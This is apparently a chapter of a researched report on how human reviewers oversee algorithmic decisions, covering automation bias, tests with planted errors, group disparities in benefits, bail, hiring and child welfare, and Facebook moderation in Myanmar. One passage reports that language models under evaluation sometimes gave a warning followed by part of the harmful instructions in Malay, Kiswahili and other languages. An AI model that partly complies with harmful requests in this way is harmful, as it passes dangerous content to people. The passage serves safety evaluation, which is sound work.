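Reviewers do not always follow a model's output. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment in the real admissions process of a selective US university, with 19,545 applications. They built two models of similar accuracy that predicted how likely each applicant was to get in, on a scale from 1 to 10. The models' scores differed for 73% of applicants. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

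Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. This difference of 0.4 percentage points could be due to chance, and it did not grow consistently when the models disagreed more. If officers had anchored strongly on the score, the effect would have been larger and more consistent.

The result is partly reassuring. The data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point, but with an admission rate of around 4%, one point would still raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. Lee and colleagues also cannot tell whether officers weighed the score sensibly or hardly looked at it. The experiment yields no catch rate, because there is no objectively correct admission decision. It shows that expert reviewers can resist the influence of a score, but not that they can notice when the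 score is wrong.

The setting probably helped. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should focus, and did not admit or reject anyone on the score alone. Officers also had recommendation letters, which the models had not used. In the benefits office, by contrast, the model flags a file and the reviewer decides whether to keep the flag.

Other research has mixed results. Lee and colleagues cite work by De-Arteaga and colleagues on a child-welfare hotline, where staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score they saw was miscalculated, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

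One plausible reason for the difference is that some reviewers know things the model does not. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier, more optimistic experiment in which people answered questions with a language model's help. They concluded that participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. They also cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone where people were already better than the AI. A benefits reviewer who can telephone an applicant has a source of knowledge the model lacks, but one who sees only the file and the score may not.

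### Remedies aimed at the reviewer's thinking

The most obvious remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a family of techniques that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier findings that such techniques reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions. But in a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three versions of cognitive forcing failed, especially with participants who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. Deciding first did not help in the heart-sound experiment either. In the last block, participants who had decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

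Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer ensures that they form a view, but they may not keep it. It may still be worth doing to preserve skill, as Schlicker and colleagues point out, and it records what reviewers thought before the AI influenced them. It also takes longer, and people may dislike it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the techniques that best reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found most frustrating.

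Explanations can help or hinder reviewers. *AI Watchdog* reports that they can make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. It also describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. A reviewer can check "Income above the limit, see payslip of 3 May" in seconds, but not a list of forty weighted factors. The outlook is worse for bias, as clinicians often fail to identify flawed or biased models even when they have tools designed to make the problems visible, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

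Showing reviewers the case against the AI's answer looks somewhat more promising. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people to answer hard questions with the help of a GPT-4 model that was right 75% of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones, so giving reviewers time for research is not enough by itself to prevent errors.

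*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a recent trial of a nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented, with 72 physicians who had training in AI. The physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light colour rating for each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

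The traffic light probably accounted for most of the effect, although the trial did not test the two parts separately. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had also read an accuracy figure, and it may have made them too trusting. The light's colours came from the average verdict of three other language models, so the physicians had a second machine opinion about where the errors were. If those models shared the first one's bias against a group, the light would show green on the very cases that needed a warning.

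A plain warning has some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned later reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of those who had not. But both groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong (24% and 21%). Longer training is still largely untested in this area. The Greek study's team is developing a course for teachers, and Megalokonomou argues that it has to show people when their own judgement is likely to fail, not just tell them that AI can be wrong.

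In the study by Beck and colleagues, half of the participants could win a bonus for accuracy, but they did no better than the rest. The bonus was only £0.75, for the top 10%, so a larger one might work better, but it would not help people who do not understand the rule they are supposed to apply. Seeing errors early did not make participants more alert either. Those whose first three AI values were all wrong did no better on the next seven than those whose first three were all right.

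### Testing reviewers with planted errors

None of these remedies is reliable enough to adopt without testing, so an office needs to know how well its own reviewers perform. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) proposes that any executive who counts human review as a safeguard should plant known errors among the cases and measure how many the reviewers catch. Researchers now test AI reviewers the same way.

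The benefits office could take old files where the right answer is certain, such as sound applications that went through a full investigation. It would then change the names, attach a wrong flag to each file and put them in the normal queue. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which files are tests. A planted file must never lead to a real refusal.

Suppose a reviewer overrides 15 of 50 planted wrong flags, a catch rate of 30%. Because the 50 files are only a sample, the true rate could be higher or lower. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 17% to 43%. Even at the upper end, the reviewer misses more than half of the wrong flags. To halve the width of the interval, the office would need four times as many planted files.

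Fifty extra files is a lot for someone who reads 100 a year. The office could instead give two planted files to each of its 25 reviewers. It would learn its overall catch rate with about the same precision, but almost nothing about any one reviewer.

The test also needs files with correct flags, because a reviewer who overrides every flag would catch every error but would also have the office pay all the irregular claims. If the reviewer who overrode 15 of 50 wrong flags also overrode 15 of 50 correct ones, the overrides would be no better than chance.

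The mix of errors in a test matters as much as their number. At the catch rates from the emissions study, reviewers would catch about 72% of the errors in a test with 40 confused digits and 10 misapplied rules, but only about 41% if those numbers were swapped. The office should therefore report a rate for each kind of error and base the mix on the mistakes it knows its model has made.

The test errors should also include missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether several AI reviewing systems caught them. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting something from the paper. Human reviewers may not have this weakness, since the physicians who checked messages to patients missed omissions and factual errors at about the same rate. Litvak did not measure false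 alarms and does not know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. Any office that writes its own test errors will face the same uncertainty about how realistic they are.

Planted errors can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. If real errors are rare and test errors are common, reviewers have more reason to check carefully during the test than after it. Planting a few files throughout the year gives a more accurate figure than running a test week.

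### What a catch rate leaves out

A good result on this test is weak evidence about systemic bias. Suppose the reviewers in the benefits office catch the same share of wrong flags in both groups. The table shows the wrong flags that remain after their review.

| Catch rate in both groups | Honest applicants refused, group A | Honest applicants refused, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 (5.3%) | 1,000 (10.5%) |
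| 30% | 350 (3.7%) | 700 (7.4%) |
| 60% | 200 (2.1%) | 400 (4.2%) |
| 90% | 50 (0.5%) | 100 (1.1%) |

Better reviewers are worth having because they prevent many wrongful refusals, but they do not change the ratio of wrongful refusals between the groups.

The catch rate may also differ between the groups, and a small test will not reveal the difference. If 25 of the 50 planted files come from each group and reviewers catch about 30% in both, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 25 percentage points either way. The office would need about 160 planted files per group to narrow that to 10 points either way.

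A planted error also has to be one that someone at the office has thought of and regards as an error. If the rules penalise irregular income, and people in group B more often have irregular income, the test treats a flag that follows the rules as correct, even though the rule itself may be unfair. Biased recommendations may not look like mistakes. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants followed severely biased hiring recommendations about 90% of the time.

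Catching errors is a different task from noticing a pattern in them, as the heart-sound experiment showed. To test whether reviewers notice patterns, the office could add wrong flags to test files from only one neighbourhood over several months, then ask the reviewers whether anything about the system had changed. If few mention the neighbourhood, the office should not rely on its reviewers to report a real bias of that kind, even if they overrode many of the wrong flags.

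## Checking what overrides do to the gap between groups

Two teams of reviewers can correct the same number of errors and still leave very different gaps between groups A and B, because the gap depends on which group's errors they correct. An overall catch rate therefore does not show how overrides affect the gap.

In the benefits office, 500 of group A's 1,000 flags and 1,000 of group B's 1,500 are wrong. Suppose that reviewers uphold every correct flag and clear the same share, c, of the wrong flags in both groups. The office then refuses 1,000 − 500c applications from group A and 1,500 − 1,000c from group B, so the ratio of refusals in B to refusals in A is

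(1,500 − 1,000c) / (1,000 − 500c)

With no review, c is 0 and the ratio is 1.5. If reviewers clear 30% of the wrong flags, the ratio falls to 1.41. If they clear 90%, it is still 1.09, and it reaches 1 only when they clear every wrong flag.

The fall from 1.5 to 1.41 does not bring honest applicants from the two groups any closer to equal treatment. The ratio falls only because irregular files, which are equally common in both groups, make up a larger share of the remaining refusals.

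Reviewers may also be better at clearing one group's wrong flags than the other's. Suppose they clear half of group A's wrong flags but only a fifth of group B's. They correct 250 + 200 = 450 errors, the same number as reviewers who clear 30% in both groups. Every override is right, and 450 people get money they are entitled to, but the ratio of group B's refusals to group A's rises from 1.5 to 1.73.

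| Share of wrong flags cleared | Errors corrected | Refusals, group A | Refusals, group B | Ratio of refusals, B to A | Honest applicant's risk of refusal, B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.50 | 2.0 times |
| 30% in both groups | 450 | 850 | 1,200 | 1.41 | 2.0 times |
| 36% in A, 27% in B | 450 | 820 | 1,230 | 1.50 | 2.3 times |
| 50% in A, 20% in B | 450 | 750 | 1,300 | 1.73 | 3.2 times |
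| 30% in A, 65% in B | 800 | 850 | 850 | 1.00 | equal |

In the row with 36% and 27%, reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors in group B, but they look even-handed in the override log because they override 18% of all flags in each group. Group B's flags are wrong more often, so reviewers who spotted errors equally well in both groups would override more of group B's flags. At a catch rate of 30%, they would override 15% of group A's flags and 20% of group B's.

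Unless reviewers catch every wrong flag, they can close the gap only by clearing a larger share of group B's wrong flags than of group A's. If they clear a share *a* of group A's, refusals are equal when they clear (1 + *a*)/2 of group B's. Even if they cleared none of group A's, they would have to clear half of group B's. In practice, closing the gap depends on whether reviewers clear a larger or smaller share of wrong flags for the group that the model treats worse.

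### Professionals who distrusted the AI and were still influenced by it

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, studied this with hiring and lending professionals. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step experiment followed by interviews.

In the first step, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could, which stood in for job performance. They also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30. The loan grew to 300 units, and they chose how much to pay back.

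The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" AI used age, education, income and a score based on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. A "generic" AI also used gender and nationality. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to work without AI, 474 to work with the fair AI and 477 to work with the generic one. The screen showed the AI's grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

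The professionals took little notice of either system. Even when the AI put one applicant two grades ahead, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the grades. This lowered their earnings, and bankers with the generic AI earned about 110 points on average when they would have earned about 120 by always following it. Professionals without AI chose no better than chance.

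In a conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The reviewers' scepticism did not make them good protection against a biased model. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and the grades influenced them only weakly but still changed which groups did well.

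Professionals without AI favoured women, and with the fair AI that preference disappeared. The generic AI pushed choices towards men, but the two publications differ on how far. The conference paper describes the outcome as discrimination against women. The longer report's detailed analysis finds that male professionals discriminated against women when using the generic AI, but describes the overall effect as a smaller bias against men.

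The generic AI made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI gave no weight to nationality, but German professionals still favoured Germans when using it. Before making any choices, both Germans and Italians had said that, on average, they preferred applicants from their own country. Professionals working without AI were also significantly less likely to choose someone from the other country, while sharing an applicant's age or gender made no significant difference. A reviewer chosen for sharing a background with some applicants may therefore be biased in their favour.

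The researchers found no sign that even a fair AI helped people to discriminate more precisely by giving them a baseline to adjust, which they had worried about. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The researchers also conclude in the conference paper that people followed the generic AI more often when it agreed with them, but that is harder to reconcile with the equal influence of preferences in all three conditions. The longer report gives conflicting accounts of whether the AI's preference for Germans swayed Germans or Italians more. It is safer to conclude that the AI's bias and the reviewer's bias add up, so they cancel out only when they point in opposite directions.

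Asking the professionals would not have revealed any of this. Despite the warning, those who used the generic AI rated its fairness as highly as the others rated the fair AI's. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it.

### What the professionals said about their role

Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the professionals for an hour each and held small workshops with seven of them. The interviewees believed they could judge an individual's circumstances better than an AI, and especially "soft" qualities such as how someone comes across in an interview. They also complained that nobody told them whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well. Without that feedback, it is hard to see how they could know whether their judgement was better.

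The interviewees' view of whom they worked for matters more for the gap between groups. They generally saw their job as representing their employer's interests, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it was part of the company's strategy. One German professional asked whether the right perspective was the candidate's or the bank's, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most interviewees did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI systems.

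Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but the attitudes suggest that a reviewer may see that a recommendation disadvantages a group and accept it because the employer seems to want it. No test of attention would detect this kind of failure. A benefits reviewer who believes the office mainly wants to save money could fail in the same way.

The interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Gaudeul and colleagues also suggest that organisations review overrides for bias. In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the EU Policy Lab, the Joint Research Centre unit that ran the study, adds that decision-makers should have access to data on their own performance and possible biases.

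### Following the AI when it fits a stereotype

Selective adherence means following the AI when its output matches one's prior view of a group and overriding it when it does not. This can create a gap between groups where the model's output had none. Suppose the office replaced its model with an even-handed one that flagged 1,000 files from each group, 500 of them wrongly. If reviewers then cleared half of group A's wrong flags but only a fifth of group B's, because they found flags on group B more believable, the office would refuse 750 people from group A and 900 from group B.

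Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for selective adherence in experiments published in 2023. Participants in the Netherlands received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether they believed it came from an algorithm or a person.

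A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many of them from ethnic minorities, of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, selective adherence is not inevitable, but other offices can't rely on a recent scandal to make their reviewers more alert.

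Prior views other than stereotypes about a group also matter. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. This can be useful when the officer is right and the system is wrong. But a fairer system will do little to correct an officer whose judgement is biased, because the officer will follow it mainly when it matches that judgement.

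### Judges who depart from a risk score

Many US judges see a score that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, often with a recommendation, and they can depart from it. In a brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that after Kentucky adopted such a tool, the pretrial release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by only 4 percentage points. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

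When judges override recommendations this often, it matters which defendants are affected. The economist Alex Albright studied this in Kentucky in 2019. According to The Intercept's summary (2020), judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail (a sum the defendant must pay to be released) when the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson, who is named in the brief, told the outlet that judges treated "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. Because the label and the recommendation were the same for both groups, this disparity came from the overrides.

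Judges in Virginia used risk scores when sentencing. A 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Stevenson and Doleac, reports that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones. The tool was supposed to reduce the prison population, but the researchers found no net reduction and detected no benefit for public safety. They found racial disparities both in the scores and in how judges used them. Judges were more likely to follow a recommendation of leniency when the defendant was white.

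In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the judges' departures as systematic and say they suggest that judges had other objectives. This is a good reason not to treat every override as an error. A judge might think that a young defendant deserves a lighter sentence whatever the score predicts, and a court may well want judges to be able to act on that. But if judges pursue an objective more readily for white defendants, they produce a gap between groups, even if each sentence has a respectable reason behind it.

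Judges may also have a personal stake in the choice. In later work, Albright compares two possible effects of a recommendation. It might inform the judge's estimate of risk, or it might make a visible mistake less damaging for the judge, who can point to the recommendation if someone they release commits a crime. These effects are usually hard to separate because scores and recommendations tend to arrive together. But according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, Kentucky had scored defendants since 1976 and later added recommendations to that system.

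Lenient bail became more common for lower-risk defendants when judges received recommendations in addition to the scores they already had. This supports the explanation that the recommendations protected judges from blame, since recommendations that only informed them should have changed nothing. A reviewer who overrides a recommendation gives up that protection. In the benefits office, a reviewer who clears a flag takes the blame if the claim turns out to be irregular, while one who upholds a wrong flag can point to the model. If the reviewer is more willing to take that risk for applicants who seem familiar or trustworthy, the overrides will help one group more than another.

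### People who copied the AI's bias

Selective adherence would at least limit the damage from an AI whose bias contradicted the reviewer's expectations, but even that limit was absent in the hiring experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for 16 jobs, including high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner and low-status jobs such as housekeeper.

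For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were equally qualified men from one other group, either Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified and was included to check whether participants were paying attention. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to pick more candidates from one group than the other. Participants did the first task without AI and the next three with simulated recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased.

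The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked similar résumés. They also tested an equal bias in favour of the other group. The table gives their estimates for the high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
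| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reduced the severe bias by about ten points but reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly. The second result is more worrying because the moderate bias was modelled on real systems. An AI that never recommends anyone from one group is unusual, and somebody would probably notice the bias without a reviewer.

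The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so choosing any three of them was defensible. An auditor who checked each decision separately would have found nothing wrong. The bias existed only in the totals, so a reviewer who caught every factual error would still have missed it.

Participants followed the AI whether its bias matched common racial stereotypes or contradicted them. Their own associations between race and status, which Wilson and colleagues measured with an implicit association test, did not predict their choices. The test times how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories. People who took it before choosing seemed about 13% more likely to pick candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for buying bias training.

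Low regard for the AI offered only limited protection against its bias. Among participants who said the recommendations had not been important to them, choices shifted by 4% on average when severe bias matched the stereotype, but by 49% when it contradicted the stereotype.

The Washington participants followed the AI far more closely than the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. One likely reason is that their candidates were equally good, and following the recommendation was an easy way to choose between them. The professionals compared candidates who differed visibly in education, income and interview score, and had just written down what they were looking for. The Washington participants were also online volunteers who had four minutes per job and didn't have to justify their choices to anyone. An experienced recruiter might do better, but one with hundreds of adequate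 applications would also have to choose quickly between many similar candidates.

### Workers who narrowed the gap

The strongest evidence in favour of reviewers comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff take reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. An algorithm gives each report a risk score based on administrative records.

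In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff at this hotline were less willing to follow miscalculated scores. A technical fault had produced the wrong scores, which gave the researchers an accidental experiment. Staff did take account of the tool in general, so they must have been reacting to something other than the score when they departed from it.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of decisions in the same county. If the algorithm had decided alone, the share of reports selected for investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With staff making the decisions, the difference was 9 points. In interviews, staff said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for limitations they knew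 the algorithm had.

That is a large reduction, and the opposite of what happened in Kentucky's courts, but the comparison is with a hypothetical system in which nobody could override the score. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that staff chose the right children, since nobody knows for certain which reports deserved an investigation. The effects on accuracy were less clear than the effect on the gap.

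*Better Together?*, a field experiment by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, partly answers these doubts. They worked with a child protection agency elsewhere in the United States and randomly varied whether its teams could see an algorithm's risk score when they discussed a report. Access to the score reduced injuries to children and narrowed racial disparities. The teams' notes suggest that having the score let them concentrate on other details of the report. They did not achieve these results simply by investigating the children with the highest scores.

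The most obvious advantage child welfare workers had over participants in the less encouraging studies was information that the algorithm lacked. Hotline staff heard the caller's allegations, while the score came from records. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw only the characteristics that the generic AI had already used, and the Washington participants had only a résumé and a recommendation. If reviewers have no information beyond the model's, their overrides can reflect little except their own preferences or chance.

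Judges often have extra information too, but it helps only when it bears on what the model gets wrong. According to The Intercept, Kentucky's tool treated defendants without a permanent address as high risk. A manager at the Bail Project, a charity that pays people's bail, said that its homeless clients do return to court with the organisation's help. A judge who knew this could correct the score for a whole group of defendants. Knowing what a defendant looks like, or how shocking the alleged crime was, may instead lead to worse decisions.

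The child welfare workers also saw reports with both high and low scores, so they had some chance to learn where the algorithm tended to go wrong. A benefits reviewer who sees only flagged files does not have that chance. The child welfare workers were looking after children's safety and saw correcting a misleading score as part of their job, while the bankers and recruiters thought their job was to serve the company. None of these studies tested which difference mattered most, and there may be others, such as the discussion within teams in the field experiment.

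The benefits office could gain more from knowing why the model goes wrong than from reviewers being more vigilant in general. Suppose that 500 of group B's 1,000 wrong flags have a single cause, such as a type of employment contract that the model misreads. If reviewers don't know this and catch 30% of the wrong flags in each group, 850 refusals remain in group A and 1,200 in group B. If the office tells them about the contract, and they clear all 500 of those flags but still catch only 30% of the rest, they correct 150 errors in group A and 650 in group B. That leaves 850 refusals in each group.

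## Choosing reviewers who know the people affected

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County probably narrowed the gap between Black and white children partly because they had information the algorithm lacked. Some of a reviewer's knowledge comes from the file or a phone call, and some from having lived or worked among people like the applicant. Cultural proximity is how far a reviewer shares the language, customs and experience of the people affected. An organisation can increase it by hiring different reviewers or sending files to different people, and Facebook and its parent company, Meta, have tried both.

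### Cultural proximity and similar qualities

Suppose that group B in the benefits office consists mainly of families from one region abroad who speak a dialect at home. A manager who wants a reviewer close to them might pick someone with a different quality:

- demographic match: a person of the same ethnicity who grew up elsewhere and speaks only the city's main language
- language skill: a translator who studied the standard language but has never heard the dialect
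- professional expertise: a benefits lawyer who knows exactly which documents the rules require
- experience of the harm: a person from another group who once lost a benefit through a wrong decision

All four could be useful reviewers, but none of them necessarily knows how group B's households work. A social worker from group A who has visited those households for fifteen years probably does. People can acquire cultural proximity, and a form that records ethnicity does not measure it.

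*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that even board-certified psychiatrists could not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate. They disagreed because of their different professional frameworks and values, not their demographic backgrounds, so a more diverse group of psychiatrists would probably not have settled the disagreement.

### What a close reviewer can see

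The most obvious advantage of these reviewers is that they can better understand what people mean. Friends may insult each other affectionately, and a compliment may be sarcastic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a study of tweets by prominent US drag queens, in which a widely used toxicity-scoring service rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. A reviewer who knew how drag queens joke with each other would be unlikely to make that mistake.

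Translation does not solve the problem. The research review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes evidence that harmful content often changes meaning in translation, so safety systems miss it. Government AI institutes had related difficulties when they tested two older language models in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the models avoided direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where bluntness would seem impolite. Someone reading a literal translation could mistake a polite refusal for a hesitant yes. In Malay, Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions, which a reader with a weak grasp of the language might miss.

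A reviewer who knows the group also knows what is normal in it. One who has worked with refugees, for example, will know that officials often enter 1 January as a date of birth when they know only the year. A reviewer without that experience may suspect a forgery, and may also be suspicious of a surname spelled two ways because two clerks transliterated it differently, or of three generations at one address. The model may flag such files because they are unusual in the city as a whole, although they are ordinary in group B.

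Noticing what is missing is harder, because the reviewer needs an idea of what should be there. If landlords in one neighbourhood always give handwritten receipts, a reviewer who knows this will ask for the receipt before upholding a flag for unproven rent. People who write AI safety tests have the same difficulty. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) points out that existing tests focus on generic harms and overlook regional ones in Southeast Asia, such as religious taboos and sensitive political speech, so native speakers wrote some of its test prompts. Careful translators would not have found the gap by checking each existing prompt.

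*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) includes a small comparison between a reviewer who had run workshops with members of the communities concerned and one who had not met them. Both judged whether AI-generated pictures were culturally appropriate, using 50 pictures of each object. Their agreement varied widely between objects and was particularly low for the guide cane, which blind people use. Some disagreements arose because the written criteria were vague, so the low agreement cannot be attributed solely to the reviewers' different contact with the communities.

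### Whether background changes what people mark as harmful

Most of the evidence concerns annotators, the people who label examples that developers use to train and test AI systems. Like reviewers, they read and judge one item at a time. Their mistakes can also end up in the systems that reviewers later check.

In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets were associated with features of African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak. Models trained on these datasets reproduced the bias. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tweets in the dialect were up to twice as likely to be labeled "offensive". The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained models on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias with all five.

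A later study by Sap and colleagues, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), suggests that hiring Black annotators would not be enough to prevent bias against African American English. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, annotators' own race did not affect how they rated posts in the dialect. Sap and colleagues suggest that people who did not speak it may have mistaken some of its ordinary markers for obscenities. An employer trying to avoid this bias would therefore do better to ask about knowledge of the dialect and test for prejudice than to rely on race.

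Researchers could not properly study such differences when datasets recorded only one final label for each item. *DICES Dataset* (2023) collected many safety ratings for each chatbot conversation and recorded each rater's gender, age group and race or ethnicity. Raters disagreed substantially, and demographic factors predicted some of the disagreement.

More recent studies reach different conclusions about how much identity matters. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tested whether annotators' backgrounds could explain why some comments had split them into opposing camps. Ethnicity and gender were consistent sources of division, although ethnicity was not one in a dataset from Sap and colleagues. *Who and What?* (2026) analysed annotators' characteristics together with features of the text. In two datasets, no single annotator characteristic remained a reliable predictor, but text features such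 as slurs and vulgar expressions did. Combinations of characteristics could still matter. Among strong conservatives, older people gave lower offensiveness ratings than younger people, while among strong liberals they gave higher ones.

Both results could be right, since groups may give similar ratings on average and still split sharply over particular comments. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that identity affects labels mainly in socially charged tasks and does not consistently explain disagreement on tasks such as judging whether two words are similar. It also warns against predicting one person's labels from their group's average. In the benefits office, a reviewer's background probably makes little difference to checking the total on a payslip, but is more likely to matter in judging whether an applicant's account of the household is believable.

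### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook had very few people who understood what users in Myanmar were writing, even as the platform became so dominant that people there often called it "the internet". At one point it had a single Burmese speaker to review flagged posts, according to the watchdog Media Matters. In 2017 it began removing posts that contained "kalar", a word often used as a slur for people of South Asian origin. Wired's *How Facebook's Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* recounts that the word also appears in harmless phrases for lentils and a type of chilli. Users who lost posts blamed the local volunteers who had been helping Facebook find dangerous content.

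In August 2017 Myanmar's military began a campaign of violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The International Court of Justice ruled in November 2026 that Myanmar had violated the Genocide Convention, as AFP reported in *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). The court's judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), has a section on a "Facebook military network" in its discussion of hate speech.

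Facebook commissioned a human rights assessment from the non-profit consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). BSR (2018) found that people in Myanmar mostly accepted Facebook's rules but thought the company enforced them badly. One interviewee said that those enforcing the rules would "need to live and breathe Myanmar". Others suggested showing reviewers the whole comment thread and looking for hateful messages that users copied and pasted.

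By November 2018, Facebook had hired 99 native speakers of Myanmar languages as reviewers. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, also reports that Facebook found 63% of the hate speech it acted on there before users reported it in the third quarter of 2018, up from 13% in late 2017. These figures do not show how much hate speech Facebook missed. Facebook was also expanding its automated detection, so the increase cannot be attributed to the new reviewers alone.

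Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) covers 232 Facebook posts that the group identified between August 2025 and July 2026 and judged serious enough for international law to permit or require their restriction. Within a month, 132 had disappeared, although the people who posted them may have deleted some. The group reported the other 100. Facebook removed three after the reports and 13 more after appeals, leaving 84 posts, or 36% of the original 232, online.

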